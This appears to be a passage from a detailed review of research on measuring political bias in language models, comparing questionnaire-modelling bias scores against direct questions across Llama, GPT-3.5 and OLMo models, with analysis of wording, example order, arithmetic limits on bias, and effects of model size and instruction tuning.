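| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.9 | 14.1 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.0 | 16.3 | 4.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 42.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 |

A variability of 1 point means that the 405B model gave nearly the same answer to every paraphrase of the direct question, probably because it has a firm default answer on this topic. Questionnaire modelling requires it to depart from that default for about half of the politicians, so the wording can affect its answers more. The extra variability is then a side effect of doing the task.

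The environment statement shows the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, but not for 405B. Answers to direct questions also varied less for Llama 3.1 8B on the free market, for GPT-3.5 on state security and stay-at-home parenting, and for OLMo on redistribution, where variability rose from 7.2 with direct questions to 32.5 with the full questionnaire.

The two larger Llama models tend to predict individual politicians' answers better on statements with more stable scores. The next table compares the variability of the scores with the model's accuracy above the baseline of always giving the more common answer.

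| Statement | 70B: variability, direct → real answers | 70B: accuracy above baseline | 405B: variability, direct → real answers | 405B: accuracy above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State security | 38.1 → 29.2 | +17.3 | 37.7 → 26.1 | +12.4 |
| Free market | 36.2 → 7.0 | +33.5 | 44.0 → 5.3 | +33.0 |
| Redistribution | 33.4 → 6.9 | +36.1 | 39.4 → 1.3 | +41.3 |
| Stay-at-home parenting | 27.9 → 17.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 → 3.5 | +20.1 |
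| Digitalization | 39.1 → 28.1 | 0.0 | 46.9 → 38.4 | −0.6 |
| Punishing criminals | 2.9 → 6.7 | +32.8 | 1.0 → 4.6 | +42.0 |
| Environment | 2.1 → 6.2 | +36.7 | 18.6 → 1.5 | +42.4 |

The variability with real answers is 7 points or less wherever accuracy is at least 20 points above the baseline, and at least 17 points everywhere else. This is probably because a model needs to rely on the exact wording of a statement only when it can't tell from the context what the politician thinks. The pattern is looser for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on the free market varied by 22.5 points even though its accuracy was well above the baseline.

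The policy questions are also more informative about some statements than others. Several relate closely to redistribution, including those on the inheritance tax, a minimum wage and public housing. Only a few relate closely to state security, such as one on banning automatic facial recognition in public spaces. The digitalization statement has a different problem, since nearly everyone agrees with it and there are few disagreements to predict.

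The statements on state security and digitalization account for 80% of the variability that remains in the 405B model. On the other five statements, its average variability is just over 3 points, compared with 25 for direct questions. Questionnaire modelling can be very stable, but only for some combinations of model and statement. The answer on state security, which flipped between two paraphrases of the direct question, is also among the least stable under questionnaire modelling.

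### The order and number of examples

Haller and colleagues also tested whether the scores depend on the order and number of examples. They put the 60 questions in six new orders, three of which kept the original last question at the end. In a separate test, they removed a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the examples, once keeping the last question and once not.

In both tests, the last example strongly influenced the bias scores. Researchers have seen this in other fields too. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of questions about medical images, tested this on 69 problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the question. Putting such an example last raised some models' accuracy by up to 71 percentage points.

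This complicates the main results because the last question was always whether Switzerland should return to a strict form of neutrality and largely give up economic sanctions. If a model simply copied the last answer, its average prediction on every value statement would be the share of politicians who want strict neutrality. If that share were 35%, the model would have a bias of about −54 points on digitalization, where 89% agree, and almost none on any statement that 35% support. Its accuracy might even beat a coin toss, since views on neutrality probably correlate with views on some of the statements. None of the models behaves quite like this, but copying may have affected each score to some degree.

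Shuffling the examples separately for each politician would largely remove the influence of any one question, and it would require no extra prompts because each politician needs a separate one anyway. A model could still copy whatever answer comes last, but the copied answers would come from across the whole questionnaire. It also seems sensible to check the effect for each new model. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which examines how models' own earlier answers affect later ones, suggests that such order effects can differ between models, releases and even system prompts (a model's standing instructions).

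Removing examples seemed to change the bias scores more than reordering them did. Haller and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the shorter context or the loss of particular questions caused this. Removing three quarters of the examples leaves only 15, and it may matter a lot whether the inheritance tax question is among them. Repeating each reduction with many random selections would help separate the two explanations. The OLMo base model no longer answered "no" every time when the context was shorter, so the long prompt was part of the cause. It is still unknown how few examples are enough for a stable score.

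The tests didn't cover the instruction or the answer labels. Haller and colleagues expected changing these to have no more effect than rewording the statement. That is doubtful for direct questions, since Schwager and colleagues found that the instruction and the option symbols often mattered more than the item in small models. Sixty examples with the same labels may well reduce this sensitivity, but nobody has measured by how much.

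### Later uses of the method

No one seems to have replicated the bias scores or the paraphrase test, either with newer models or with respondents from another country. All the stability results above therefore come from one research team, one questionnaire and models released in 2024 or earlier. Barmettler's study used the same Smartvote questionnaire but asked the models directly and added arguments for and against each proposal, so it can't confirm or refute these results.

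The closest follow-up, *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026), trained models to answer as particular people and used the method of Haller and colleagues as a baseline. The paper measured how well that method predicts answers, but not bias or stability. Its score, macro-F1, gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one.

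| Respondents and possible answers | Random guessing | Always the person's or party's most common answer | Examples in the prompt (three models) | Training with reasoning (three models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Swiss candidates: yes, no | 50.0 | 37.4 | 56.0 to 66.2 | 65.1 to 70.7 |
| 6 German parties: yes, neutral, no | 33.3 | 27.4 | 26.2 to 28.2 | 49.4 to 53.2 |
| 21 US voters: yes, neutral, no | 33.3 | 23.0 | 19.2 to 23.2 | 38.4 to 45.4 |

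The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Magistral 24B. With examples in the prompt, all three did better than chance on the Swiss yes/no questions but worse than chance once "neutral" was a possible answer. Their scores with the neutral option were close to what they would have got by always giving the same answer, so they may have mostly done that.

This test was harder than the original. Berdoz and colleagues showed the model only examples on the same topic as the question. Their Swiss data has 48 training questions on 12 topics, so a typical prompt contained about four examples instead of 60. The results suggest that the success Haller and colleagues had with two answers, after dropping neutral ones, may not carry over to the many surveys that offer a neutral option. Because the prompts contained so few examples, the results don't show that questionnaire modelling fails with a full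 questionnaire.

Other researchers have developed the idea of predicting answers from earlier ones, mostly to simulate respondents accurately. *SCBO* chooses the examples closest in meaning to each question instead of showing the whole questionnaire. It also puts several related questions into one prompt, starting with those that have the closest examples. On four large surveys and with models as recent as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, this method used less than half as many tokens as asking one question per prompt and was generally more accurate. Choosing the most relevant examples could also help with statements like the one on state security, but the effect on bias scores is unknown.

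*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) trains a model on people's complete questionnaires. The model learns to predict each answer from the same person's preceding answers, and the question order changes during training so that what it learns isn't tied to one order. When it later generates a respondent, however, it works from its own previous answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) also uses generated answers this way, including up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers in each prompt. When generating respondents, both methods are therefore closer to a sequential questionnaire than to questionnaire modelling.

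A replication with current models would be fairly easy. Some leading models, such as GPT-6 Astra, don't provide token probabilities, but the method doesn't need them. Collecting one written answer for each of the 192 politicians instead adds a standard error of at most 3.6 points to the bias score, and less if the model is confident in its predictions. That is small compared with the variation between paraphrases, so any extra computing time would be better used on more wordings and shuffled examples.

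## What a questionnaire-modelling bias score means

Suppose a replication found that a model's predictions on stay-at-home parenting were 30 points below the share of politicians who agree, under every wording and every order of examples. The score would be stable, but it could still mean that the model leans against stay-at-home parenting, tends to write "no", or is bad at predicting Swiss politicians.

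### Positions and predictions

A questionnaire-modelling bias score measures how far a model's predictions about a population lean to one side, while a direct question records the position the model gives as its own. A model could always answer "no" when asked whether punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them, and still predict correctly which politicians say "yes". It would have a clear stated opinion and a bias score of about zero.

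Haller and colleagues define bias in relation to context, so they prefer to measure predictions. They also argue that the method separates bias from the ability to follow instructions, since it can score even base models.

That separation is incomplete. A model can learn only the format from the examples and still get a bias score. Haller and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether scores are comparable between a model like OLMo, which answers "no" to almost everything, and a model whose answers depend on the question's political content.

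The objection that direct answers may be closer to a model's default leaning matters in practice, because someone who asks a chatbot about state surveillance doesn't usually paste in sixty answers from a politician first. But a direct question also has a context, though a nearly empty one. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, adding one sentence about the questioner's politics changed many of the answers. A direct question therefore measures the default in one particular situation, though a common one, which seems a good reason to report both measures.

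A model's own opinions and its predictions of other people's may be related. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave four models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to pay or contest a faulty traffic ticket. They told each model which option it had chosen and asked how many people would agree. Each model's estimates favored the assigned choice in three of the four dilemmas. If current models do the same with opinions they express unprompted, their predictions would partly reflect their own positions. However, the models tested are old, and the experiment gave them no information about individual people.

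A model can also make biased predictions about individuals when it has a fairly accurate picture of the population. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models either answer 59 economic survey questions as individual Americans or state what percentage of Americans would choose each option. For the instruction-tuned Olmo 3.1 32B, the average error was 0.35 when it stated percentages and 0.64 when it answered as individuals. Giving every option an equal share would have given an error of 0.58. The model could describe the distribution fairly well but couldn't reproduce it one person at a time. Questionnaire modelling is closer to answering as individuals, although sixty real answers are much more informative than the single trait, such as party or income, that described each group in this experiment.

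### How accuracy limits bias

Bias and accuracy are partly tied together by arithmetic. Suppose a model gives a plain "yes" or "no" for each of n people. Let Y be the number of false "yes" predictions and N the number of false "no" predictions. Correct predictions contribute equally to the predicted and the real share of "yes", so they cancel out, which leaves

bias = (Y − N) / n

The error rate counts the same mistakes but adds them:

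1 − accuracy = (Y + N) / n

The difference between two counts can't be larger than their sum, so

|bias| ≤ 1 − accuracy

A model that is correct for 90% of people can have a bias of at most 10 points in either direction, and reaches that limit only if all its mistakes go the same way.

Low accuracy allows a large bias but doesn't require one, as the imaginary Model Z showed. On state security, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was right about 71.9% of politicians and had a bias of 0.0, so its errors in the two directions balanced. (The discussion by Haller and colleagues describes a strong bias against this statement in both the 70B and the 405B model, but their tables give 0.0 and −19.8.)

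The published bias scores average probabilities instead of plain answers, so they obey a related limit. With qᵢ as the predicted probability of "yes" and aᵢ as the real answer,

|bias| ≤ (1/n) Σ |qᵢ − aᵢ|

The right-hand side is the mean absolute prediction error, which can be much larger than the error rate. The Llama 3.1 70B base model predicted 88.3% of politicians correctly on digitalization, yet its bias was −23.5 points, twice the limit for plain answers. Its average probability of "yes" was about 65%, which is enough to count as a "yes" prediction but well below the 89% of politicians who agreed. Because even a correct prediction can be off by up to 50 points, accuracy alone limits the size of the bias only to 1 − accuracy/2, or 56 points for this model.

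Temperature can change the sign of a score. A model that gave every politician a 65% chance of agreeing on digitalization would have a bias of about −24 at a temperature of 1. With greedy decoding, the same model would always output "yes" and have a bias of +11. Haller and colleagues note that their scores depend on temperature and used 1 throughout.

Across eight models and seven statements, they found a correlation of −0.63 between accuracy and the absolute size of the bias. They interpret this as a sign that a model's ability to use the examples influences its bias score. Some of the correlation must come from the arithmetic, since a model with high accuracy and confident predictions can have only a small bias. For individual statements, the correlation was significant only for redistribution, digitalization and the environment. With eight models, though, a correlation has to be stronger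 than about 0.71 to be significant, so the other four results are only weak evidence against a relationship.

### The statement on stay-at-home parenting

The published percentages imply that 164 politicians took a side on whether it is best for a child if one parent stays at home, and that 115 of them (70.1%) said no. A model that always answers "no" would have an accuracy of 70.1% and a bias of −29.9. Four of the five instruction-tuned models came very close to this. In the table, the average probability of "yes" is the bias score plus the 29.9% of politicians who agreed.

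| Model | Accuracy | Bias score | Average probability of "yes" | "Yes" predictions across all seven statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 70.1% | −29.9 | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | −28.9 | 1% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.1% | −28.8 | 1% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.1% | −26.5 | 3% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 90.2% | +2.2 | 32% | 52% |

Label bias is the obvious explanation for OLMo's result. The other three models with 70.1% accuracy answered "yes" about half the time overall, so they showed no general bias towards "no".

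*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on legal texts and concludes that in English they lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The counts don't really support this. When Llama 3.1 8B had two neutral options, it chose the first one 2,915 times out of 3,394. When the question was reworded as "Do you disagree...?", "no" meant the same as that first option, so a preference for the word "no" should have raised the count. Instead, it fell to 1,390. A tendency to reject whatever the question proposes fits better, and could also produce a "no" on parenting. It would not explain why Llama 3.1 8B predicted too many "yes" answers on the environment, where its bias was +30.6.

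Some models' failure to use the context clearly contributed to their bias scores. On the parenting statement, the 405B model was right about 90.2% of the politicians, so the politicians' other answers contained useful information that the other models didn't use. The 70B model could use such information elsewhere, since it was right about 95.5% of politicians on the free market. GPT-3.5 failed much more broadly. Its accuracy exactly matched that of a constant answer on five of the seven statements and was within a percentage point of it on a sixth, so on those six statements questionnaire modelling was in effect a direct question.

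Ignoring the context explains why a model's answer stays the same, but not why that answer is "no". The "no" could come from a default leaning against the statement, or it could be a sensible guess, because "no" is the best single prediction about a Swiss politician whose views on parenting are unknown. A well-calibrated guesser would put about 30% on "yes" and have no bias, whereas these models put 3% or less. The score of about −30 is therefore compatible with both a political stance and an overconfident guess that is right for most politicians.

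The base models' bias had the opposite sign, also for a reason unrelated to politics. The 70B base model's bias was +21.0, compared with −26.5 after instruction tuning, and Haller and colleagues cite this as an example of tuning reversing a bias. But the base model's average probability of "yes" was 51%, so tuning moved it from near indecision to a firm "no", not from support to opposition. Any model that stays near 50% will overestimate agreement with an unpopular statement and underestimate agreement with a popular one. For both Llama base models, the two largest biases were in this direction and were on parenting and digitalization, the two statements with the most lopsided human answers.

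Missing answers can also hide a model's bias. OLMo's base model never predicted "yes", so its bias on parenting should be −29.9, but the published bias is −5.4, with an accuracy of 64.6%. Both published figures would fit if the model gave no usable answer for 52 of the 164 politicians, and if those cases counted as errors in the accuracy but were left out of the bias score. Only six of the remaining 112 politicians would then have said "yes", so a model that always predicts "no" would look almost unbiased.

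A model can also make errors by relying too much on context. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option. Jev put the share of Americans who consider men and women similar in workplace abilities at 61.3%, close to the real 63.3%. For women who had described their values as traditional, it predicted 19.7%, but the real share was 62.4%. Including the answer about values made the prediction much worse, apparently because the model inferred too much from it. In questionnaire modelling, such stereotyping could create a bias that has little to do with the model's own stated opinions.

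Opposite statements like those of Faulborn and colleagues would help to separate these explanations, because a model with a consistent position on parenting should switch to "yes" when the statement is reversed. Barmettler used a similar check on the Swiss referendums, where Grok 4.20 voted no on 91% of proposals with a progressive "yes" side and 94% of those with a conservative one. He attributes this to aversion to change, since a "yes" generally means changing something. A preference for the word "Nein" would produce much the same result, whereas a left-wing or right-wing lean would make the two rates differ more.

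Researchers should also choose a demanding baseline for accuracy. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares models' predictions of individual answers with four simple statistical predictors, including the most common answer and a lookup based on demographic traits. Haller and colleagues used only the most common answer. For a parliament, a better baseline would predict each politician's answer from their party, because a model could beat the most common answer just by inferring each politician's party.

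### Placing the scores on a political scale

A bias towards "yes" has a political direction only once someone has labelled agreement with each statement as liberal or conservative. Haller and colleagues did this and plotted the models' scores accordingly. Only GPT-3.5 leaned consistently, towards the liberal side. The researchers conclude that their bias scores may not generalize to political bias overall.

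The table repeats the exercise with the published scores for six statements. Agreement on redistribution and the environment counts as liberal, and agreement on the other four counts as conservative. The table omits digitalization, which fits neither side well. Positive numbers are liberal. The last row shows a model that answers "no" to every statement.

| Model | State security | Free market | Redistribution | Parenting | Punishing criminals | Environment | Average |
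|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +45.2 | −29.4 | +19.1 | +28.8 | +46.2 | +41.9 | +25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −31.5 | +6.9 | +3.7 | +28.9 | +26.4 | +30.6 | +10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | −4.2 | +4.9 | +26.5 | +18.8 | +10.8 | +9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +19.8 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −2.2 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +2.5 |
| OLMo 7B | +68.1 | +17.5 | −26.8 | +29.9 | +48.8 | −51.9 | +14.3 |
| Always "no" | +45.4 | +62.0 | about −50 | +29.9 | +48.9 | −52.0 | about +14 |

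GPT-3.5 does stand out, although its scores lean the other way on the free market. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B also lean liberal on most statements, so the claim that they have no systematic lean is weaker than for the 405B model. Their averages are small enough that different wording could change them noticeably.

OLMo's row is the best reason not to read the average as a political position. OLMo looks more liberal than any of the Llama models, but its average is almost the same as that of a model that always says "no". Such a model looks liberal because "yes" is the conservative answer on four of the six statements. Having "yes" be the conservative answer on half the statements and the liberal answer on the other half would remove most but not all of this effect, because the score also depends on how many politicians agree with each statement.

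### Changing the population

The bias score compares a model's answers with those of a particular group of people, so it can change even if the model's behavior doesn't. A model that always says "no" has a bias of about −30 on parenting compared with Swiss politicians. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say children are better off with a parent at home*, 59% of US adults held that view in 2016, which would give the same model a score of about −59. In Pew's *Are children better off when one parent has a job*, 43% of US teenagers agreed in 2024, for a score of about −43. Pew worded its questions differently, so the scores based on its surveys are only approximate, but the largest of the three is about twice the smallest for identical behavior.

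A model that uses the context should be less sensitive to the choice of population, because other people's answers would change its predictions too. It wouldn't be immune. Kloos, Karch and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, show that the bias of counted predictions depends on how common the true "yes" answers are, even when a classifier's error rates stay fixed. Suppose a model wrongly predicts "yes" for 20% of the people who said no, and "no" for 10% of those who said yes. If α is the real share of "yes", then

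bias = 0.2(1 − α) − 0.1α = 0.2 − 0.3α

The bias is +11 points if 30% of people agree, +2 if 59% agree and −7 if 89% agree. It is zero only when two thirds agree. Publishing the two error rates next to the bias score would let readers see how the score depends on the share who agree, and whether the model does worse on people who say yes or on people who say no.

On parenting, choosing politicians over ordinary voters may have made little difference. Swissinfo's *Why are Swiss mums assumed to be 'stay-at-home'?* reports a similar level of agreement on a related question: more than a third of Swiss men and about a quarter of women believe that a child suffers when the mother works outside the home. On relations with the European Union, *Likeminded?* reports that Swiss candidates are generally on the same side as voters but favor integration more and hold more extreme views. That is another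 reason models might be less accurate with a sample of voters, which would leave more room for bias.

Smartvote's ordinary users would be a much larger source of answers, but *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) finds that they are younger, more urban and more likely to prefer left-leaning parties than Swiss voters in general. Researchers could weight the users' answers to match the electorate, as pollsters do, though weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

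The language of the questions adds another uncertainty. Smartvote offers its questions in the four national languages and English, and Haller and colleagues used lightly edited English versions throughout. The politicians probably answered mostly in German or French, so the scores combine their answers with a model's response to an English translation. How much this matters probably depends on the model. In Barmettler's referendum experiment, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the votes, while Mistral Large did so on 50%. Haller and colleagues suggest using questionnaire modelling to compare a model's biases across languages. The politicians' recorded answers would stay the same, so any change in the score would come from the model or the translation.

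## How results differ with model size, family and training

Larger models look less biased in questionnaire modelling but more biased when asked direct questions. Using questionnaire modelling, Haller and colleagues found that the bigger Llama 3.1 models predicted politicians' answers better and had smaller bias scores. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models directly about the 38 statements of the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat, and the larger models gave answers further to the left. Debevc and colleagues found a similar trend on the Political Compass.

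| Procedure and models, from small to large | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire modelling: Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B, 70B, 405B | Accuracy | 64.1%, 83.9%, 88.8% |
| The same | Average size of the bias score, ignoring its sign | 28.7, 9.4, 5.0 |
| Direct questions: 7–8B, 32B and 70B models | Lean to the left on the Wahl-O-Mat | 9%, 14%, 22% |
| Direct questions: Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Economic answers that point left (chance: 50%) | 50%, 56%, 61%, 71% |
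| Direct questions: Qwen 3 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | The same | 55%, 59%, 65%, 67% |

### Why both can be true

The direct-question studies measure how far a model's answers lie from a fixed neutral point. Random answers average out to that point, so weak models score low because their answers are noisy. Questionnaire modelling measures a model's error in predicting people's answers, and more skilled models make smaller errors.

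A toy calculation shows how the two can diverge. Suppose a model responds to the content of a share s of the questions and falls back on something else for the rest. With direct questions the fallback is random and cancels out, while in questionnaire modelling it is a habitual answer with a bias of b. If L is the lean the model would show by responding to every question, then

measured lean = s × L

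bias score = (1 − s) × b

If a model's underlying lean (L) and b are both 30 points, then at s = 0.1 its measured lean is 3 and its bias score is 27. At s = 0.9, its measured lean is 27 and its bias score is 3, although L is the same.

This works only if the two fallbacks differ. They do, because Debevc and colleagues arranged the answer options so that a preference for a letter or a position cancels out, while nothing in questionnaire modelling cancels a preference for "no". On the digitalization statement, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right about only 15.2% of the politicians and had a bias of −73.1. That statement alone accounts for more than half of the drop in average bias between the 8B and 70B models.

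If size mainly makes a model respond more consistently to the propositions, larger models should also be better at expressing any position they are told to take. The Political Compass data allow a rough test of this. The next table gives the percentage of answers that point in the expected direction, first for economic items and then for social items. The expected direction is libertarian-left in the first two columns of results and authoritarian-right in the third. The chance level is 50% throughout.

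| Model | No character | Told to play a left-libertarian | Told to play a right-wing authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 / 57 | 57 / 63 | 50 / 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61 / 65 | 78 / 89 | 74 / 76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71 / 70 | 84 / 94 | 77 / 81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55 / 55 | 56 / 63 | 50 / 56 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59 / 60 | 60 / 72 | 57 / 59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65 / 64 | 74 / 82 | 57 / 66 |
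| Qwen 3 32B | 67 / 69 | 79 / 89 | 67 / 75 |

When asked to, larger models moved further both left and right. On social items, Gemma 3 27B was 20 points above chance by default and 44 points above it when playing a left-libertarian, so its default lean was 45% of the lean it could express. For the other models above 1B, that share ranged from 38% to 54%, with no upward trend. The default lean on social items therefore grew about as fast as the ability to express one. On economic items, the share was irregular in Gemma and lower in the two larger Qwen models than in the two smaller ones. This fits the explanation well, although playing a character is an imperfect measure of ability, because a model that already leans left starts closer to the left-wing character's answers.

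With no character assigned, Gemma 3 27B chose the two strong options less often than the 1B model did, but its answers were more often in the same direction.

The choice of models can't explain the contradiction, because the same two models gave both results. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was markedly further towards the libertarian left than the 8B version, which was more centrist. In questionnaire modelling, the 70B version's average bias was two thirds lower than the 8B version's.

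The order of the answer options could also explain part of the libertarian shift. The researchers always listed "Strongly disagree" first, and a model that tends to pick the first option scores closer to the authoritarian end. If small models do this more than large ones, some of the shift comes from that difference. The shift also varied by language, and in Turkish and Slovenian even the 70B model stayed near the centre.

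### How solid the trend with size is

Exler and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two with 32 billion and two with 70 billion. Ranking the models by their lean also put them in order of size. If size were irrelevant, seven independent models would fall into that order once in 210 times. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models aren't independent, since four of them are Llama models.

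Each model answered each statement only once in German and once in English, with one prompt per language. Translation alone moved the score by 3.5 percentage points on average, and by 6.8 for Llama 2 7B. The gap between 9% and 14% is therefore unreliable, while the gap between 9% and 22% is more credible. The middle size class consists entirely of reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Simplescaling S1, so its result mixes the effects of size and reasoning. In experiments by Debevc and colleagues, switching Qwen 3 to its reasoning mode moved it 0.33 points left on the economic axis, although other settings changed too.

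The scoring adds a further complication. For each statement, a party gets one point if the model gives the same answer, half a point if they are one step apart and nothing if they are opposed. Exler and colleagues then share out the seats of an imaginary parliament according to these totals and calculate

θ = Σ pᵢnᵢ / Σ nᵢ

where nᵢ is a party's number of seats and pᵢ its place in the chamber, from −1 for the Left to 1 for the far-right AfD. The published percentages are the size of θ, which was on the left for every model. A model that always says "neutral" gets half a point against every firm party position, so the seats come out nearly equal and θ is close to zero.

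Some of what looks like a stronger lean in larger models may be a greater willingness to take a side. Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, used the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2024 European election. In English, Llama 2 7B answered "neutral" so often that the site couldn't match it with parties, while Llama 3 70B never answered "neutral". Llama 3 8B never did either, and its match with the Pirate Party was 84.2%, close to the 85.5% of Llama 3 70B. The gap was wider for the pro-European party Volt, at 81.6% against 90.8%. Size isn't the only influence on willingness to take a side, since Llama 2 70B was also neutral on many English statements.

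The seating order also puts the Greens in the middle of the five parties, so agreeing with them counts as centrist. Llama 3 70B had 88.2% agreement with the Greens in the German version of the earlier test. A θ of 22% therefore doesn't mean that a model is 22% of the way to the far left.

The trend with model size has less support in larger samples of models. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 43 models questions from US surveys on immigration, abortion, the presidential race and which party handles issues better. Among the 30 open models, which ranged from 2 to 176 billion parameters, size did not significantly predict political orientation. Gemma 2 9B and 27B were the two models closest to the Republican side, with scores of −0.37 and −0.39.

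Their score should have made a size effect easier to see, because it penalizes inconsistency:

score = (share Democratic − share Republican) × (1 − H / log₂3)

Here H is the entropy of the answers, which is zero if they all fall into one category and log₂3 if they spread evenly over Democratic, Republican and neutral. A model with 80% Democratic answers and 10% in each of the other two categories scores 0.70 × 0.42, or about 0.29. If larger models answer more consistently, they should score further from zero. But Peng and colleagues sorted the scores into three groups before testing for an effect of size. This discards a lot of information, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Faulborn and colleagues also saw little effect, but only between 7B and 13B Llama models and between 7B and 40B Falcon models.

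A larger model can also appear more right-wing than a smaller one. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' positions on bills in the US Congress with legislators' votes. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B was closer to the Democrats and the 70B version was closer to the Republicans, but on the Political Compass the 70B version was the more left-wing of the two. On the six Swiss value statements with a clear political direction, the same two models leaned liberal by almost the same amount on average. It is therefore too general to say that larger models are more left-wing. A safer conclusion is that larger models respond more consistently, which makes whatever lean the instrument elicits easier to see.

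The evidence that bias falls with model size under questionnaire modelling is also limited, as it comes from three models of one family and seven statements. The size of the bias fell on six of the seven statements from 8B to 70B, and on five from 70B to 405B. The clearest exception is state security, where the 405B model had a larger bias than the 70B model and was right about slightly fewer politicians.

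### What instruction tuning changes

In questionnaire modelling, instruction tuning seems to have made the 8B model much more biased. Its average bias was 12.8 before tuning and 28.7 after. The 70B model's average bias barely changed, from 9.2 to 9.4.

Both comparisons are misleading, because a model can get a low bias score without distinguishing between politicians. A model that gave every politician a 50% chance of saying "yes" would have an average bias of 11.6 on these seven statements, close to the figures for both base models. The 70B base model was not far from this. Its predictions had an overall standard deviation of only 9 points, part of which came from differences between statements. For politicians answering the same statement, the published averages imply a standard deviation of roughly 6 or 7 points before tuning and over 30 afterwards.

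Relative to how much each model's predictions varied overall, the 70B base model was less stable under rewording than its tuned version. The 8B base model was more stable than its tuned version on this measure, so low overall variation doesn't explain the stability of every base model.

The 70B model's average bias did not change, but its bias on individual statements shifted by 15 points on average. The shift was by far the largest on stay-at-home parenting, where the bias changed sign.

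The accuracy figures show the effect of tuning more clearly than the bias scores do. The table's second column gives the side that usually agrees with the statement, and the last column gives the result of always choosing the more common answer.

| Statement | Who tends to agree | 8B: base → tuned | 70B: base → tuned | More common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State security | Right | 30.8 → 45.4 | 26.5 → 71.9 | 54.6 |
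| Free market | Right | 39.7 → 87.7 | 60.9 → 95.5 | 62.0 |
| Parenting | Right | 15.2 → 70.1 | 22.0 → 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Punishing criminals | Right | 22.4 → 72.4 | 24.1 → 83.9 | 51.1 |
| Redistribution | Left | 77.3 → 91.3 | 82.0 → 88.4 | 52.3 |
| Environment | Left | 81.4 → 66.7 | 77.4 → 88.7 | 52.0 |
| Digitalization | Nearly everyone | 74.9 → 15.2 | 88.3 → 88.9 | 88.9 |

The base models did well on the two left-wing statements and very poorly on most of the right-wing ones. The 70B model's accuracy on the statement about punishing criminals was 24.1%, much worse than guessing, so it must have distinguished the two camps but assigned them the wrong answers.

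A model would produce this pattern if it simply predicted "yes" for people who had often said "yes". Many of the 60 policy questions propose something the left favors, such as a minimum wage or an inheritance tax, so left-wing politicians probably say "yes" more often. The model would then be right about redistribution and the environment and wrong about state security and crime. Haller and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but they could check it by comparing each prediction with the number of "yes" answers in the prompt. If this explanation is correct, the base models were continuing a pattern of words, and tuning taught them to use the content of the answers. Tuning didn't help the 8B model on digitalization or the environment.

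Tuning moved both Llama models in the liberal direction. On the six political statements, the 8B model's average rose from −1.8 to +10.8 and the 70B model's from −3.2 to +9.5. A model that always gives 50% would score about −2 or −3, so neither base model had a visible lean. The parenting statement alone accounts for more than half of the shift in both models, and a firm "no" to it could be an overconfident guess about Swiss politicians.

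Faulborn and colleagues, using direct questions, likewise found base models near the center and tuned models further left in all three open families they tested. But their base models gave poorer answers, and the estimates were very uncertain. One Llama 7B base model scored as moderately left-wing when prompted with "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing when prompted with "Please respond to the provided statement". Neither study can show whether tuning creates a lean or makes an existing one measurable.

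### Differences between families

Size alone predicts little. OLMo 7B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 8B, yet after tuning, OLMo predicted 37.1% of answers correctly and Llama 64.1%. Tuning lowered OLMo's average bias only from 50.8 to 46.0, and both figures reflect its tendency to answer "no" more than its politics.

GPT-3.5 shows the opposite mismatch between size and performance. Haller and colleagues put it at about 175 billion parameters, although OpenAI published that figure only for the earlier GPT-3. It behaved like the 8B Llama, with an accuracy of 65.8% and an average bias of 30.8. Haller and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained it not to follow a simulated person's earlier answers too closely, to prevent extreme replies and attempts to bypass its safety rules. That may be right, but GPT-3.5 did use those answers on redistribution, one of the most partisan statements in the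 set, and was correct about 81.4% of politicians. A general reluctance to use earlier answers would not explain that result.

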